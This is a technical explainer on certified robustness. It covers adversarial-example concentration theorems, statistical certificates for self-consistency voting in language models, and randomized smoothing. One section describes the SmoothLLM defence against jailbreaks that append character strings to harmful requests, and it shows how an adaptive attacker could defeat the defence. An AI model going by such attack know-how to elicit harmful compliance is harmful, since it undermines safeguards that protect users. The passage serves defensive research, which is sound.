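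If a linear classifier made no errors in 10,000 runs at σ = 0.1, the same formula would put its boundary at least 0.32 from x. For a neural network, those runs would give no lower bound on the distance to the nearest error, because the error region could have a thin spike that reaches almost to x but that random noise rarely lands in.

Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to show that, for any classifier, if at least 1% of the noisy copies of x are misclassified at σ = 0.1, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. This result bounds the distance to an error from the noisy copies x + ε, not from x itself, and it assumes that every noisy copy has the same correct label as x.

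A classifier that errs exactly when the noise is longer than 38.96 would misclassify 1% of noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph. Because the length of the noise hardly varies, half of the noisy copies would lie within 0.17 of an error, but the clean photograph would be 38.96 away from the nearest error.

For any base classifier, a 99% vote at σ = 0.1 also certifies a radius of 0.23 at x. No attack of that length on x can therefore change the majority vote, even though half of the noisy inputs may lie within 0.23 of a point that the base classifier gets wrong.

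Ford and colleagues had to rely on measurements for clean images. For each test image, they found the noise level that causes a 1% error rate and used a standard attack to search for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the relationship between the noise level and the distance to the error found was close to that of a linear classifier. A CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images deviated most from this relationship, with errors further away than it predicts.

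The match is looser for individual images. With noise of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.25, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.19. An attack aimed at any wrong class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for "miniature poodle".

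For the noisy copies themselves, all five networks were already close to the isoperimetric limit, so making the networks much more robust requires far fewer errors under noise. To double the distance to the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.47 at σ = 0.1, a network would have to reduce its error rate from 1% to at most 1.6 in a million. Training with noise does not bring error rates close to that level. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images correctly classified 99.9% of its training images at σ = 0.15 but only 77.5% of new images with the same noise.

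A noise test can still help expose a defence that does not work. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that stronger attacks had already defeated, including JPEG compression and random resizing. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. The test is not conclusive, because one MNIST network became more robust to small perturbations without improving under noise.

### Are adversarial examples unavoidable?

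The argument about noisy copies works because their distribution is known. Several researchers have gone further and claimed that natural inputs are also so concentrated that nearly all of them lie close to an error. Gilmer and colleagues proved this for their spheres. If a classifier is wrong on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% implies an average distance of at most about 0.10, and the networks they trained came close to this limit.

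Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved a general version. Let a(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie further than b from a set containing at least half of all inputs. In a concentrated space, a(b) falls quickly as b grows. Take a classifier with an error rate above a(b₁). The theorem has two parts:

- More than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error.
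- All but a share a(b₂) of inputs lie within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

The proof of the first part is by contradiction. Let S be the set of inputs further than b₁ from every error, and suppose it contains at least half of all inputs. By the definition of a, all but a share a(b₁) of the inputs lie within b₁ of S. The errors make up more than that share, so at least one error lies within b₁ of a point in S, which contradicts the definition of S. For the second part, we know from the first that the inputs within b₁ of an error make up more than half of the total, so we can apply the definition of a to them.

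For some distributions the distances are very small. If the 150,528 numbers in a photograph were independent of one another, a concentration inequality by Michel Talagrand would imply that, for any classifier with a 1% error rate, changing at most 1,178 of them (0.8%) is enough to turn 99% of photographs into errors. In real photographs the numbers are far from independent, since neighbouring pixels tend to look alike.

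The theorem also requires a nonzero error rate, so it does not apply to a perfect classifier, such as the ellipsoid network with correct coefficients. An altered input counts as an error only if the classifier's answer differs from the correct label of the altered input. The theorem shows that a nearby error exists but does not give an attacker an efficient way to find it.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves similar results for spheres and for the cube of possible pixel values, provided that the data are not packed too densely into any part of the space. Its guarantee for ℓ∞ attacks is much weaker on the cube than on the sphere. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies isoperimetric arguments to the network instead of the data, for convolutional networks with random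 weights.

### The objection from structured data

The limit on density is a demanding condition in high dimensions. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, restate the sphere result of Shafahi and colleagues. On a sphere of radius 1, the share of a class that lies within b of an error is at least

1 − Aβ · exp(−(d − 1)b²/2),

where A is the highest density of the class at any point and β is a normalising constant. For d = 150,528 and b = 0.1, the exponential is about 10⁻³²⁷. The bound therefore becomes useless only if Aβ reaches 10³²⁷, which sounds impossible. But shrinking a patch of the sphere by 1% in every direction divides its area by about 10⁶⁵⁷ and raises the density of the data inside it by the same factor.

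Pal and colleagues construct a case in which the bound fails. The inputs of one class lie around a fixed point on the sphere, at distances spread evenly from 0 to 0.1. The other class covers the rest of the sphere uniformly. The first class has unlimited density at the fixed point, so the bound guarantees nothing, but a flat cut between the classes is still robust. In high dimensions, an attack of length 0.01 against this cut succeeds on 10% of the first class and almost none of the second.

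Pal and colleagues also prove a converse. If a classifier robust to attacks of length b exists, at least one class must have nearly all its inputs in a region whose volume shrinks at least as fast as exp(−db). People recognise photographs despite small changes, so Pal and colleagues infer that natural images probably occupy such regions. They call such data "concentrated", which is nearly the opposite of what concentration means in the impossibility theorems.

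Even if each class occupies a small volume, a robust classifier may not exist, because two classes could occupy the same small region. But if the regions are more than 2b apart, a classifier can assign each class every point within b of its region and withstand attacks of length up to b. This does not show that training will find such a classifier.

### Measuring concentration on real images

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested the concentration assumption on image collections. They looked for a set containing, say, 5% of the images, with as few other images as possible close enough for an attack to move them into it. A classifier that was wrong on exactly this set would have an ordinary error rate of 5%, and its error rate under attack would be the share of images in or near the set. Finding a set with few images nearby therefore shows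 that concentration does not prevent robustness at that level.

No program can search all possible sets. For ℓ∞ attacks, one method grouped the densest images into clusters, covered the clusters with boxes and used everything outside the boxes as the error set. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) searched half-spaces instead. On artificial Gaussian data, where the smallest possible share is 84.13%, this search found a half-space with 84.18%, whereas the box method found nothing useful. The half-spaces also gave much lower figures on real images. The last two columns of the table show the estimated error rate under attack.

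| Images and ℓ∞ attack | Required ordinary error | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 0.3 | 5% | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5% | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

Real networks do far worse. The 2019 paper compared its estimates with networks that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, attacks of 8/255 raised one such network's error rate from 12.7% to 53.0%, whereas the box method gave 29.2% for a similar ordinary error rate. On MNIST, the network's error rate under attack was 10.7% and the box method gave 8.3%, which suggested that the network was nearly as robust as possible. But the half-space method gave 1.8% for an almost identical ordinary error rate, so the apparent limit came from the search method. Prescott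 and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of networks' vulnerability on these datasets.

The best error sets, meaning those with the fewest inputs nearby, may be ones that no trained classifier would have. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) consider two Gaussian clusters, one for each class. The best error set is a half-space on the far side of one cluster, where classification is easiest, but real classifiers make most of their mistakes between the clusters.

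They therefore searched only sets of images that were, on average, about as ambiguous as those that leading robust networks misclassify. They measured ambiguity using labels from many people for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For attacks of size 8/255 and an ordinary error rate of 8%, the restriction lowered the estimated limit on accuracy under attack from about 90% to 82%. The best network in their comparison reached 66%.

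The 82% is an estimate from a limited search, so the true limit could be higher. It applies only to classifiers whose mistakes are at least this ambiguous. Even if the estimate is accurate, concentration and ambiguous images leave 16 percentage points of the shortfall unexplained.

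## Do the same arguments hold for repeated sampling from language models?

Self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, samples several replies to the same question from a language model, extracts the final answer from each, and selects the most common one. If the replies are independent, concentration inequalities apply to this vote as they do to the vote of a smoothed classifier. They bound the probability that the selected answer differs from the model's most probable answer to that prompt. They do not cover altered prompts, because self-consistency has no equivalent of the half-space theorem, and they do not show that the answer is correct.

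### How many replies does a vote need?

Let p₁ be the share of the model's most common answer, p₂ the share of one rival, and Δ = p₁ − p₂ the gap between them. Score each reply +1 if it gives the most common answer, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise. The mean score is Δ, and the rival can tie or win only if the average of n scores is zero or less, which is at least Δ below the mean. The scores span an interval of length 2, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of this by exp(−nΔ²/2). Setting the bound equal to α gives

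n = 2 ln(1/α) / Δ².

With shares of 40% and 20% and α = 0.05, 150 replies are enough. Halving the gap Δ would quadruple that number. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, derive this bound and sharper ones that use the shares themselves. One of them replaces exp(−nΔ²/2) with (1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)ⁿ, which reduces the 150 replies to 86. For small gaps, the number of replies still grows like 1/Δ². According to *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026), the number of samples grows only like 1/Δ when choosing the best of N answers, but this requires a verifier, a program or model that can judge answers.

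The calculation so far covers only one rival answer. If there are K possible answers, the union bound multiplies the bound on the error probability by K − 1. Answers to the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so K is 1,000 and the number of replies needed rises from 150 to 496.

Many questions have no such list. When the small open model gpt-oss-20b answered olympiad science problems, 64 replies contained about 38 different answers on average, and 1,024 replies contained about 250. A Bonferroni correction needs a fixed K, and counting the answers seen so far leaves out those that have yet to appear. The union bound also fails if the list is infinite, because each answer with a share near zero adds about exp(−np₁²/2) to the total. This makes the total infinite, even though nearly all of these answers will never appear.

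### Certificates that do not need a list of answers

A user can avoid the problem by merging all the rivals into one, as Certify does, and testing whether the leading answer has more than half the votes. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) takes this approach, running a betting test for every answer that appears and certifying the first to pass. At α = 0.05 this takes roughly 150 replies if the answer's true share is 60%, and about eight if it is 90%. A reward model, which scores replies for quality, helps to set the bets. Bad scores can delay a certificate but not invalidate it. An answer with 40% of the votes never qualifies, however far it leads its rivals.

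*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) gives a stopping rule that works for any number of distinct answers and doesn't require a majority. The rule uses a bound on cumulative shares that holds for every answer at once. It stops after k replies if the most common answer's share exceeds the runner-up's by more than 3η, where η = √(ln(2k(k + 1)/α)/(2k)). After 20 replies at α = 0.05, 3η is 1.48, but the gap between two shares can't exceed 1. Even if every reply were the same, the rule would need 53 replies to stop. The paper concludes that the rule saves no samples at its budget of 20.

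Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's Martingale Majority Certificate divides the replies into three groups: the current leader, the runner-up and all other answers combined. One betting test compares the leader with the runner-up, and another compares the leader with the other answers combined. Sampling stops when both tests reach 1/α. If the leader is not really the most common answer, at least one of these comparisons must be false, so each test can use the full α.

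The comparison with the remainder is stricter than necessary. Suppose the leader has 35% of the votes, the runner-up has 20%, and hundreds of rare answers share the other 45%. The leader is more common than any other answer but less common than the rare answers combined, so the test should almost never certify it. Testing more runners-up individually makes the remainder smaller.

In *CITE*, Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) argue that the proof also has a gap. The leader and runner-up can change during sampling, but the gamblers keep the money they won on earlier pairs. The published theorem limits the error when the same comparison is false in every round, but a false certificate requires a false comparison only in the round where sampling stops. They fix this by keeping a separate account for each combination of leader and runners-up, which brings back a union bound over those combinations.

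### The CITE algorithm

CITE (Certification by Intersection-union Testing with E-processes) tests whether one target answer is more common than every other. The user must choose the target before the test begins, for example by taking the most common answer from a separate batch of replies. The algorithm draws replies one at a time and updates three quantities, each with a failure probability of α/3.

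**A bet against the runner-up.** For a rival answer a, a gambler starts with 1 and stakes a fraction λ of the money on each reply. The money grows by a factor of 1 + λ if the reply is the target, shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ if it is a, and otherwise stays the same. After N(target) and N(a) votes the gambler has

(1 + λ)^N(target) · (1 − λ)^N(a).

If the target is no more common than the rival a, Ville's inequality says that the probability of the money ever reaching 3/α is at most α/3. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 60. With λ = 1/2 and starting money of 1, 20 votes for the target and 5 for the rival bring the total to 104, which is above the threshold. A sixth vote for the rival would reduce it to 52, which is below. The best λ depends on the unknown shares, so CITE divides the starting money among several values of λ.

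CITE checks only the rival with the most votes so far. A gambler betting against a rival has less money the more votes that rival has, so if the bet against the runner-up passes, the bets against all other observed rivals pass too. Voráček's two-bound rule for smoothed classifiers uses the same idea.

The lower bound L on the target's share comes from a confidence sequence built by betting, like Voráček's. L is the highest share q for which a gambler who bets that the target appears more often than q has reached a wealth of 3/α.

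**An upper bound on unseen answers.** An answer with share u is still unseen after t replies with probability (1 − u)ᵗ. CITE takes as its bound U the smallest u for which

u⁻¹ · (1 − u)ᵗ ≤ α/3.

At t = 100 and α = 0.05, the right side is 0.0167. At u = 0.066, the left side is 0.934¹⁰⁰/0.066 ≈ 0.0164, so U is about 0.066. After 100 replies, the user can assume that no unseen answer has a share above 6.6%. After 1,000 replies, the limit is about 0.9%.

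The factor u⁻¹ comes from a union bound over all possible answers. CITE in effect gives an answer with share u a failure probability of (α/3) · u, whereas Bonferroni gives every answer the same failure probability. The shares add up to 1, so the total is α/3 even if there are infinitely many possible answers, and the user does not need to know any of the shares. Checking after every reply requires no further correction, because an answer that is unseen now was also unseen when U first fell below its share, so each answer has only one chance to cause an error. For a single answer named in advance, the limit after 100 replies would be 4.0% instead of 6.6%.

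CITE certifies the target once the bet against the runner-up has reached 3/α and L is above U. This certification is wrong if some rival is at least as common as the target. The error probability is at most α because an error requires at least one of three events, each with probability at most α/3. If the rival has appeared by the time CITE stops, the bet against it must have reached 3/α. If it has not appeared, L can be above U only if L is above the target's true share or U is below the rival's.

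### Why the number of answers drops out

Ota and colleagues prove that the average number of replies before CITE stops is at most a constant times

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/Δ)) / Δ² + (ln(1/α) + ln(1/p)) / p,

where p is the target's share and Δ is its lead over the strongest rival. The first term is the cost of beating the runner-up, and the second is the cost of ruling out an unseen rival. The number of possible answers does not appear in either.

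A sample of t replies can contain at most t different answers. The proof uses this to show that the runner-up's count exceeds its expected value by at most about √(t ln t) on average, however many possible answers there are. This limits how much a rare answer that collects extra votes by luck can delay the bet against the runner-up, even when there are thousands of rare answers.

No method can avoid the second term, up to its logarithm. Suppose the target's share is p in one model, and in another half of that share belongs to an answer nobody has seen yet. Any method that reliably tells the two models apart needs an average of at least ln(1/α)/(p ln 2) replies, which is 18 for p = 0.24 and α = 0.05. Ota and colleagues also prove that any method needs on the order of p · ln(1/α)/Δ² replies to tell the target from its closest rival. CITE is therefore within constant and logarithmic factors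 of the optimum, except when p is very small.

### How often does CITE certify an answer?

In simulations with α = 0.05, Ota and colleagues compared CITE with a fixed-sample Bonferroni test and the Martingale Majority Certificate (MMC). The table shows how often each method certified the true most common answer within 128 replies.

| Simulated model | Target's share | Lead | Bonferroni | CITE | MMC |
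|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 answers | 60% | 45% | 100% | 100% | 86.8% |
| 1,000 answers | 35% | 15% | 16.6% | 21.0% | 0.2% |
| 5,000 answers | 24% | 21.5% | 80.4% | 89.2% | 0.0% |

With 1,000 answers, CITE reached 93.2% and Bonferroni 87.4% by 512 replies, while MMC was still at 0.2% after 2,048. With 5,000 answers, MMC caught up by 512 replies, which its two-test version should not be able to do with a 24% share. When the target was deliberately wrong, CITE never certified it, while MMC certified it in up to 1.4% of runs, below the permitted 5%.

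Ota and colleagues then collected 1,000 replies per problem from two open models, Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-20b, and repeatedly resampled from those replies. They used 30 AIME problems from 2026, ten olympiad science problems and 72 emergency-room cases, in which the model had to choose a triage level and where to send the patient. The rates below are for 1,024 resampled replies, with the most common answer as the target.

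| Model and task | Bonferroni | CITE | MMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, AIME | 82.5% | 94.4% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, science | 53.0% | 56.3% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, emergency room | 11.1% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20b, AIME | 82.5% | 82.9% | 55.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, science | 42.9% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, emergency room | 92.1% | 91.5% | 86.1% |

The 11.1% for Bonferroni is probably an artefact, because the test appears to need at least two different answers before it can run. It never certified anything on the three AIME problems where all of Qwen's replies agreed, although unanimous votes should be the easiest to certify. In the emergency-room cases Qwen gave only 1.1 different answers on average, so this requirement would affect most of them. If unanimous batches counted as certified, Bonferroni's 82.5% on AIME would rise to about 94%, almost the same as CITE.

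CITE's clearer advantage is that it can stop early, whereas a user of the Bonferroni test has to choose the number of replies in advance. CITE needed an average of 12 replies on Qwen's emergency-room cases and 114 on the AIME problems it certified. It needed nine if the replies were unanimous.

Weighting the votes can help or hurt. A second version of CITE multiplies each vote by a confidence score, here the model's own probability for the answer, and certifies the answer with the largest weighted share. On the science problems with gpt-oss-20b, weighting reduced the certification rate at 512 replies from 38.2% to 24.2%. A poor score can also change which answer is certified, since the answer with the largest weighted share may differ from the most common one.

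### Replies that share a beginning

All these bounds assume independent replies. An operator can save computation by generating the beginning of a solution once and drawing many continuations from it, but these continuations are correlated.

Suppose a model starts with one particular plan 30% of the time and then answers "12" in 90% of continuations. With any other plan it never answers "12", so "12" makes up 27% of its answers overall. If an operator samples one plan and then 100 continuations of it, 30% of the time about 90 of the answers will be "12", and a majority test at α = 0.05 will almost certainly certify it. That certificate is wrong about the model, because "12" is the majority answer only among continuations of that one plan.

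Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, distinguish these two claims as realised reliability, which concerns the beginning that the model drew, and population reliability, which concerns the average over all beginnings. They prove that the usual betting test keeps its guarantee for the realised claim, because the replies are independent once the beginning is fixed. For the population claim, the chance of a false certificate can approach the share of beginnings that favour the answer, whatever α is.

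More continuations do not help. If two replies with the same beginning have correlation ρ, the average of n replies is as variable as an average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This number never exceeds 1/ρ. In the example ρ is 0.86, so 100 continuations are worth about 1.2 independent replies.

The remedy is to draw several beginnings independently, average the votes within each, and run the betting test on the averages. In a simulation where 37% of beginnings favoured an answer that was not favoured overall, the ordinary test wrongly certified that answer 32% of the time. The corrected test had an error rate of at most 3.3% in the hardest case, where an answer gets exactly half the votes on average. If only the number of replies matters, it is best to draw one reply per beginning. If each beginning also takes as much compute as c replies, the best number of replies per beginning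 is about √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ), which is six for c = 4 and ρ = 0.1.

Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe's experiments with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, concern the related problem of pooling votes from many questions to judge a model as a whole. They did not measure the correlation between replies with a shared beginning. They took 30 replies to each of 150 AIME problems, used 10 to choose an answer, and used the other 20 to test whether that answer had a majority. The test certified an answer on 24% of the problems, but the chosen answers averaged about 42% of the votes. Certificates for single problems therefore do not show that the model usually has a majority answer on AIME, and the corrected test never certified that claim. For a single question with separately generated replies, ρ is zero and the original guarantees hold.

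### Agreement is not correctness

All of Qwen's 1,000 replies to the last of the 30 AIME problems gave the answer 243, but the correct answer is 393. CITE certified 243 after nine replies in every trial. The certificate was valid because 243 is the model's most common answer. CITE also certified wrong answers to two other problems in every trial. The model had little room to reason because the prompt told it to solve each problem in under 100 tokens (short pieces of text), but no certificate based on agreement can detect such errors.

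More votes can even lower accuracy. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority of 11 replies is right 25% of the time, and the majority of 101 only 2%. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, call voting a "mode amplifier" because it moves towards the most common answer exponentially fast, right or wrong. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, wrong answers outvoted correct ones on more than a quarter of the problems for both models they tested, gpt-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With unlimited votes, accuracy on a test set approaches the share of questions on which the most common answer is right, which can be higher or lower than the accuracy of single replies.

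Certifying accuracy requires questions with known answers, and testing many settings on the same questions creates another multiple-testing problem. Li and Long compared 25 combinations of prompts and sampling settings for gpt-4.1-mini on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and computed an ordinary 95% upper bound on the best combination's error rate. In 22.5% of random splits of the data, the error rate on the remaining questions exceeded this bound.

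Their solution is a PAC-Bayesian bound with a prior over the settings instead of over network weights. Choosing a setting with prior probability P adds ln(1/P) to the bound's numerator, so choosing among M equally probable settings adds ln M, the same logarithm as in a Bonferroni correction. The bound also stays valid whenever the user stops collecting questions. Li and Long applied it to votes of one, three, five or nine replies, using 659 labelled questions. The chosen setting had an error rate of 3.9% on new questions, and the certified upper bound was 10.9%. Choosing among four settings contributed only 1.4 of the 21.3 in the numerator, and most of the rest came from allowing the user to stop at any time.

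### Voting over altered prompts

None of these certificates protects against an attacker who changes the prompt. SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, targets attacks that add a string of characters to a harmful request to make the model comply. The defence makes N copies of the prompt, changes a fixed share of the characters in each at random, and runs the model on every copy. A checker labels each reply as refusal or compliance, and the system returns a reply that agrees with the majority label.

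The defence relies on attack strings being fragile, while people and models can still read an ordinary request with a few typing errors. Robey and colleagues formalise this by assuming that an attack fails whenever at least k characters of its string change. The chance that the vote defeats the attack can then be calculated by counting.

Suppose a prompt has 200 characters, 100 of which form the attack string, and the defence replaces ten characters at random positions. At least five of the replacements fall in the attack string with probability 62.6%. If k = 5, this is the probability that the attack fails on a single copy. By the binomial distribution, the attack then fails on a majority of copies with probability 81% for 11 copies and above 99% for 101.

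If the attack can withstand one more change, so that k = 6, the defence's chance of success on a single copy falls to 0.374. Because this is below one half, adding copies makes the vote less likely to succeed. The defence works 19% of the time with 11 copies and less than 1% with 101. Replacing 20 characters instead of 10 would raise the chance for a single copy above 90%, but would make ordinary prompts harder to understand. The guarantee depends heavily on k, which the defender does not know.

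In *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), Adarsh Kumarappan and Ayushi Mehrotra argue that this strict assumption rarely holds in practice. They assume instead that an attack still succeeds with probability at most η after k or more changes, and they estimate the attack's success rate from experiments. In the example with k = 5, each copy then defeats the attack with probability at least 0.626 · (1 − η). For η = 0.1, the guarantee for 11 copies falls from 81% to 67%. Once η is above about 0.2, a single copy's guaranteed chance of defeating the attack is below one half, and adding copies makes the guarantee worse.

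The half-space theorem needs no such assumption, because noisy copies of an image before and after a small attack overlap, whatever the classifier does. In the SmoothLLM example, the copies do not overlap. If the attacked prompt differs from a harmless one in 100 characters and the defence replaces only ten in each copy, no copy of one can match a copy of the other. A model could treat the two groups of copies completely differently, so only observations of real models and attacks can support the claim that the attack will fail.

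The binomial calculation in SmoothLLM follows from sampling theory, but k and η are empirical. Testing more attacks gives a better estimate of η for attacks of the same kind, but an attacker who knows about the defence can look for a string that survives more changes. CITE and the Martingale Majority Certificate need only independent replies from an unchanged model, which an operator can get by generating each reply separately. Li and Long's accuracy bound also follows from sampling theory, but it assumes that future questions come from the same source as the labelled ones, and users may well ask other kinds of questions.

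## How tight are the guarantees in practice?

For any image, the certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that changes a smoothed classifier's prediction, and the length of any successful attack is an upper bound. If the two are far apart, either the certificate is too conservative or the attack is too weak, and telling which requires further evidence.

### What attacks on smoothed classifiers found

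Cohen and colleagues attacked their own ImageNet classifier, smoothed at σ = 0.25. For each photograph that it classified correctly with a certified radius R, they used the network's gradients to search for a perturbation that changed the smoothed classifier's prediction. They found one within 1.5R for 17% of the photographs and within 2R for 53%, so for just over half of the photographs the certified radius is at least half of the true one. If the decision boundaries were flat, a good attack would succeed on every photograph just beyond R. Either the boundaries are usually further away than that, or the attack often failed to find them.

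*Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) found a much larger gap with attackers who knew less. Its three attacks, RayS, SurFree and HSJA, use only the label that the classifier returns. Each attack could make up to 2,000 queries per image on 200 ImageNet photographs. The successful perturbations were at least 30 times as long as the certified radii. One of the networks was trained with noise, as Cohen and colleagues recommend, at the same σ of 0.25, so the attacks probably account for most of the difference between a factor of 2 and a factor of 30.

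The attacks also did worse when the defender took fewer votes, which supports this reading, since the number of votes does not move the boundary of the ideal smoothed classifier. All three attacks find the boundary by binary search, repeatedly testing the midpoint between an image that gets the right label and one that gets a wrong label. With few votes, the label near the boundary is almost random, and the search ends in the wrong place. HSJA, which needs a point exactly on the boundary, sometimes crashed. An attacker who has the network's weights does not depend on this search.

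Certified and measured robustness can also rank classifiers differently. The noise-trained network at σ = 0.25 had larger certified radii than an ordinary network smoothed at σ = 0.15, but the two were equally accurate and equally robust to the attacks.

### Where the gap comes from

Finite sampling accounts for little of the gap. When 99% of the votes agree, it lowers the radius by less than 2% with 100,000 runs and by about 5% with 10,000. The loss is larger only for images so stable that they reach the sampling ceiling.

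Treating all rival classes as one does not weaken the guarantee if a single rival gets all the remaining votes. It weakens the guarantee more at high noise, when votes are spread over many classes. In Voráček's comparison on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, bounding the runner-up separately raised the average radius by 22%.

Neither part comes close to a factor of two for a typical image. The rest comes from weak attacks and the half-space assumption, which places all the losing votes on one side of x, where a single attack can reach them.

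Delattre and colleagues, in the 2025 paper that introduced class partitioning, tried to explain the effect of the half-space assumption by the smoothness of real networks. In the worst case of the standard proof, the score of a class jumps from 1 to 0 across a plane. If a network's score can change by at most L per unit of distance, it cannot jump, and its steepest descent is a ramp of width 1/L. They put this ramp in place of the half-space in the slope argument of Salman and colleagues. That argument limits the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) to 1/σ, where p is the smoothed score. With the ramp, the limit at p = 1/2 becomes

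L · (2Φ(1/(2Lσ)) − 1) / φ(0),

which is always below 1/σ. A lower slope means that an attack must be longer to close the same gap, so the radius grows.

Delattre and colleagues illustrate their radius with L = 4 and σ = 0.12. The slope limit is then 7.0 instead of 8.3, which makes the radius about 18% larger for scores near one half. The gain shrinks to about 11% for scores near 0.99.

The value of L for a real network depends heavily on how it is measured. Multiplying together each layer's largest stretch factor gives a safe but often very loose upper bound. Delattre and colleagues also searched for the steepest change within a distance of 0.15 of actual CIFAR-10 images. They compared ResNet-110, a standard 110-layer network, with LiResNet, which is designed to keep the product small.

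| Network and training noise | Local estimate of L | Product over layers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, none | 235 | 2.34 × 10¹⁰ |
| ResNet-110, σ = 0.25 | 25 | 3.19 × 10¹² |
| ResNet-110, σ = 0.5 | 19 | 9.71 × 10⁹ |
| ResNet-110, σ = 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.32 × 10¹¹ |
| LiResNet, none | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet, σ = 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |

Training with noise makes both networks much smoother around the images, but for ResNet-110 the product over layers does not reflect this at all. A ramp one ten-billionth of a unit wide is effectively a jump, so the product bound cannot improve the radius.

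For ResNet-110, however, the local estimate hardly improves the radius either. With L = 19 and σ = 0.5, the formula above raises it by about 0.05%, because the ramp is only a tenth as wide as the standard deviation of the noise. Smoothness in this sense matters for networks like LiResNet under weak noise. When Delattre and colleagues tested LiResNet at σ = 0.12, the adjusted radius brought certified accuracy closer to accuracy under attack. At the noise levels that researchers normally use for ResNet-110, the shape of the decision regions is a more likely explanation for the gap between the two accuracies. Ettedgui and colleagues' experiment with larger noise balls also suggested this.

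The adjusted radius is also not a certificate, as Delattre and colleagues acknowledge. Their search may miss the steepest point, so it gives a lower bound on L, but the proof needs an upper bound. The theorem also requires the bound to hold wherever the noise lands. They searched only a ball of radius 0.15, while noise with σ = 0.12 on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 6.7. The robustness they measured is probably a little too high as well, because they did not aim the attack at the smoothed classifier itself.

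### Certified accuracy since 2019

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Later figures are much higher, mainly because the base classifiers classify noisy images more accurately.

The most important change was to remove the smoothing noise from the image before classifying it. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this in a single step by placing a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures, in front of an ordinary classifier. The half-space theorem applies to any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a classifier, so the certificate holds without a new proof.

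Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, addressed the errors the denoiser leaves behind. If the true noise is σε and the model estimates it as σε̃, the denoised image is x + σ(ε − ε̃). The classifier was not trained on images with this kind of error. Carlini and colleagues had already improved results by training the classifier on denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues instead start from a random noise pattern, change it in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and train on the denoised result.

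| ImageNet base classifier | Certified at radius 0.5 | At radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained with noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 37% |
| Denoiser and ordinary classifier | 62% | 54% |
| Denoiser and classifier trained on cleaned images | 68% | 59% |
| Denoiser and classifier trained on the hardest noise | 74% | 64% |

The last three rows come from Hedayatnia and colleagues, who certified only 100 photographs. A 95% confidence interval for the 74% runs from about 64% to 82%, and the six-point lead over the row above is a difference of six photographs. On CIFAR-10, where they used 500 images, the same three steps gave 45.2%, 57.0% and 62.8% at radius 0.5, compared with 43% for Cohen and colleagues' method. In their comparison, the adversarial training method that Salman and colleagues published in 2019 reaches 63.4% at that radius, slightly more than the new method, but only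 39.6% at radius 1.0, compared with 46.6% for the new method.

Better statistics cannot explain these gains, because Hedayatnia and colleagues used the same Certify procedure as Cohen and colleagues with a tenth as many samples, which by itself would slightly lower the radii. The size of the classifier matters a great deal. With the same denoising method and an untouched ResNet-110, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 was 45.2%. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured 57.0% with a much larger transformer as the classifier. By comparison, averaging scores instead of votes and bounding the runner-up separately gained about two percentage points in Delattre and colleagues' earlier experiments.

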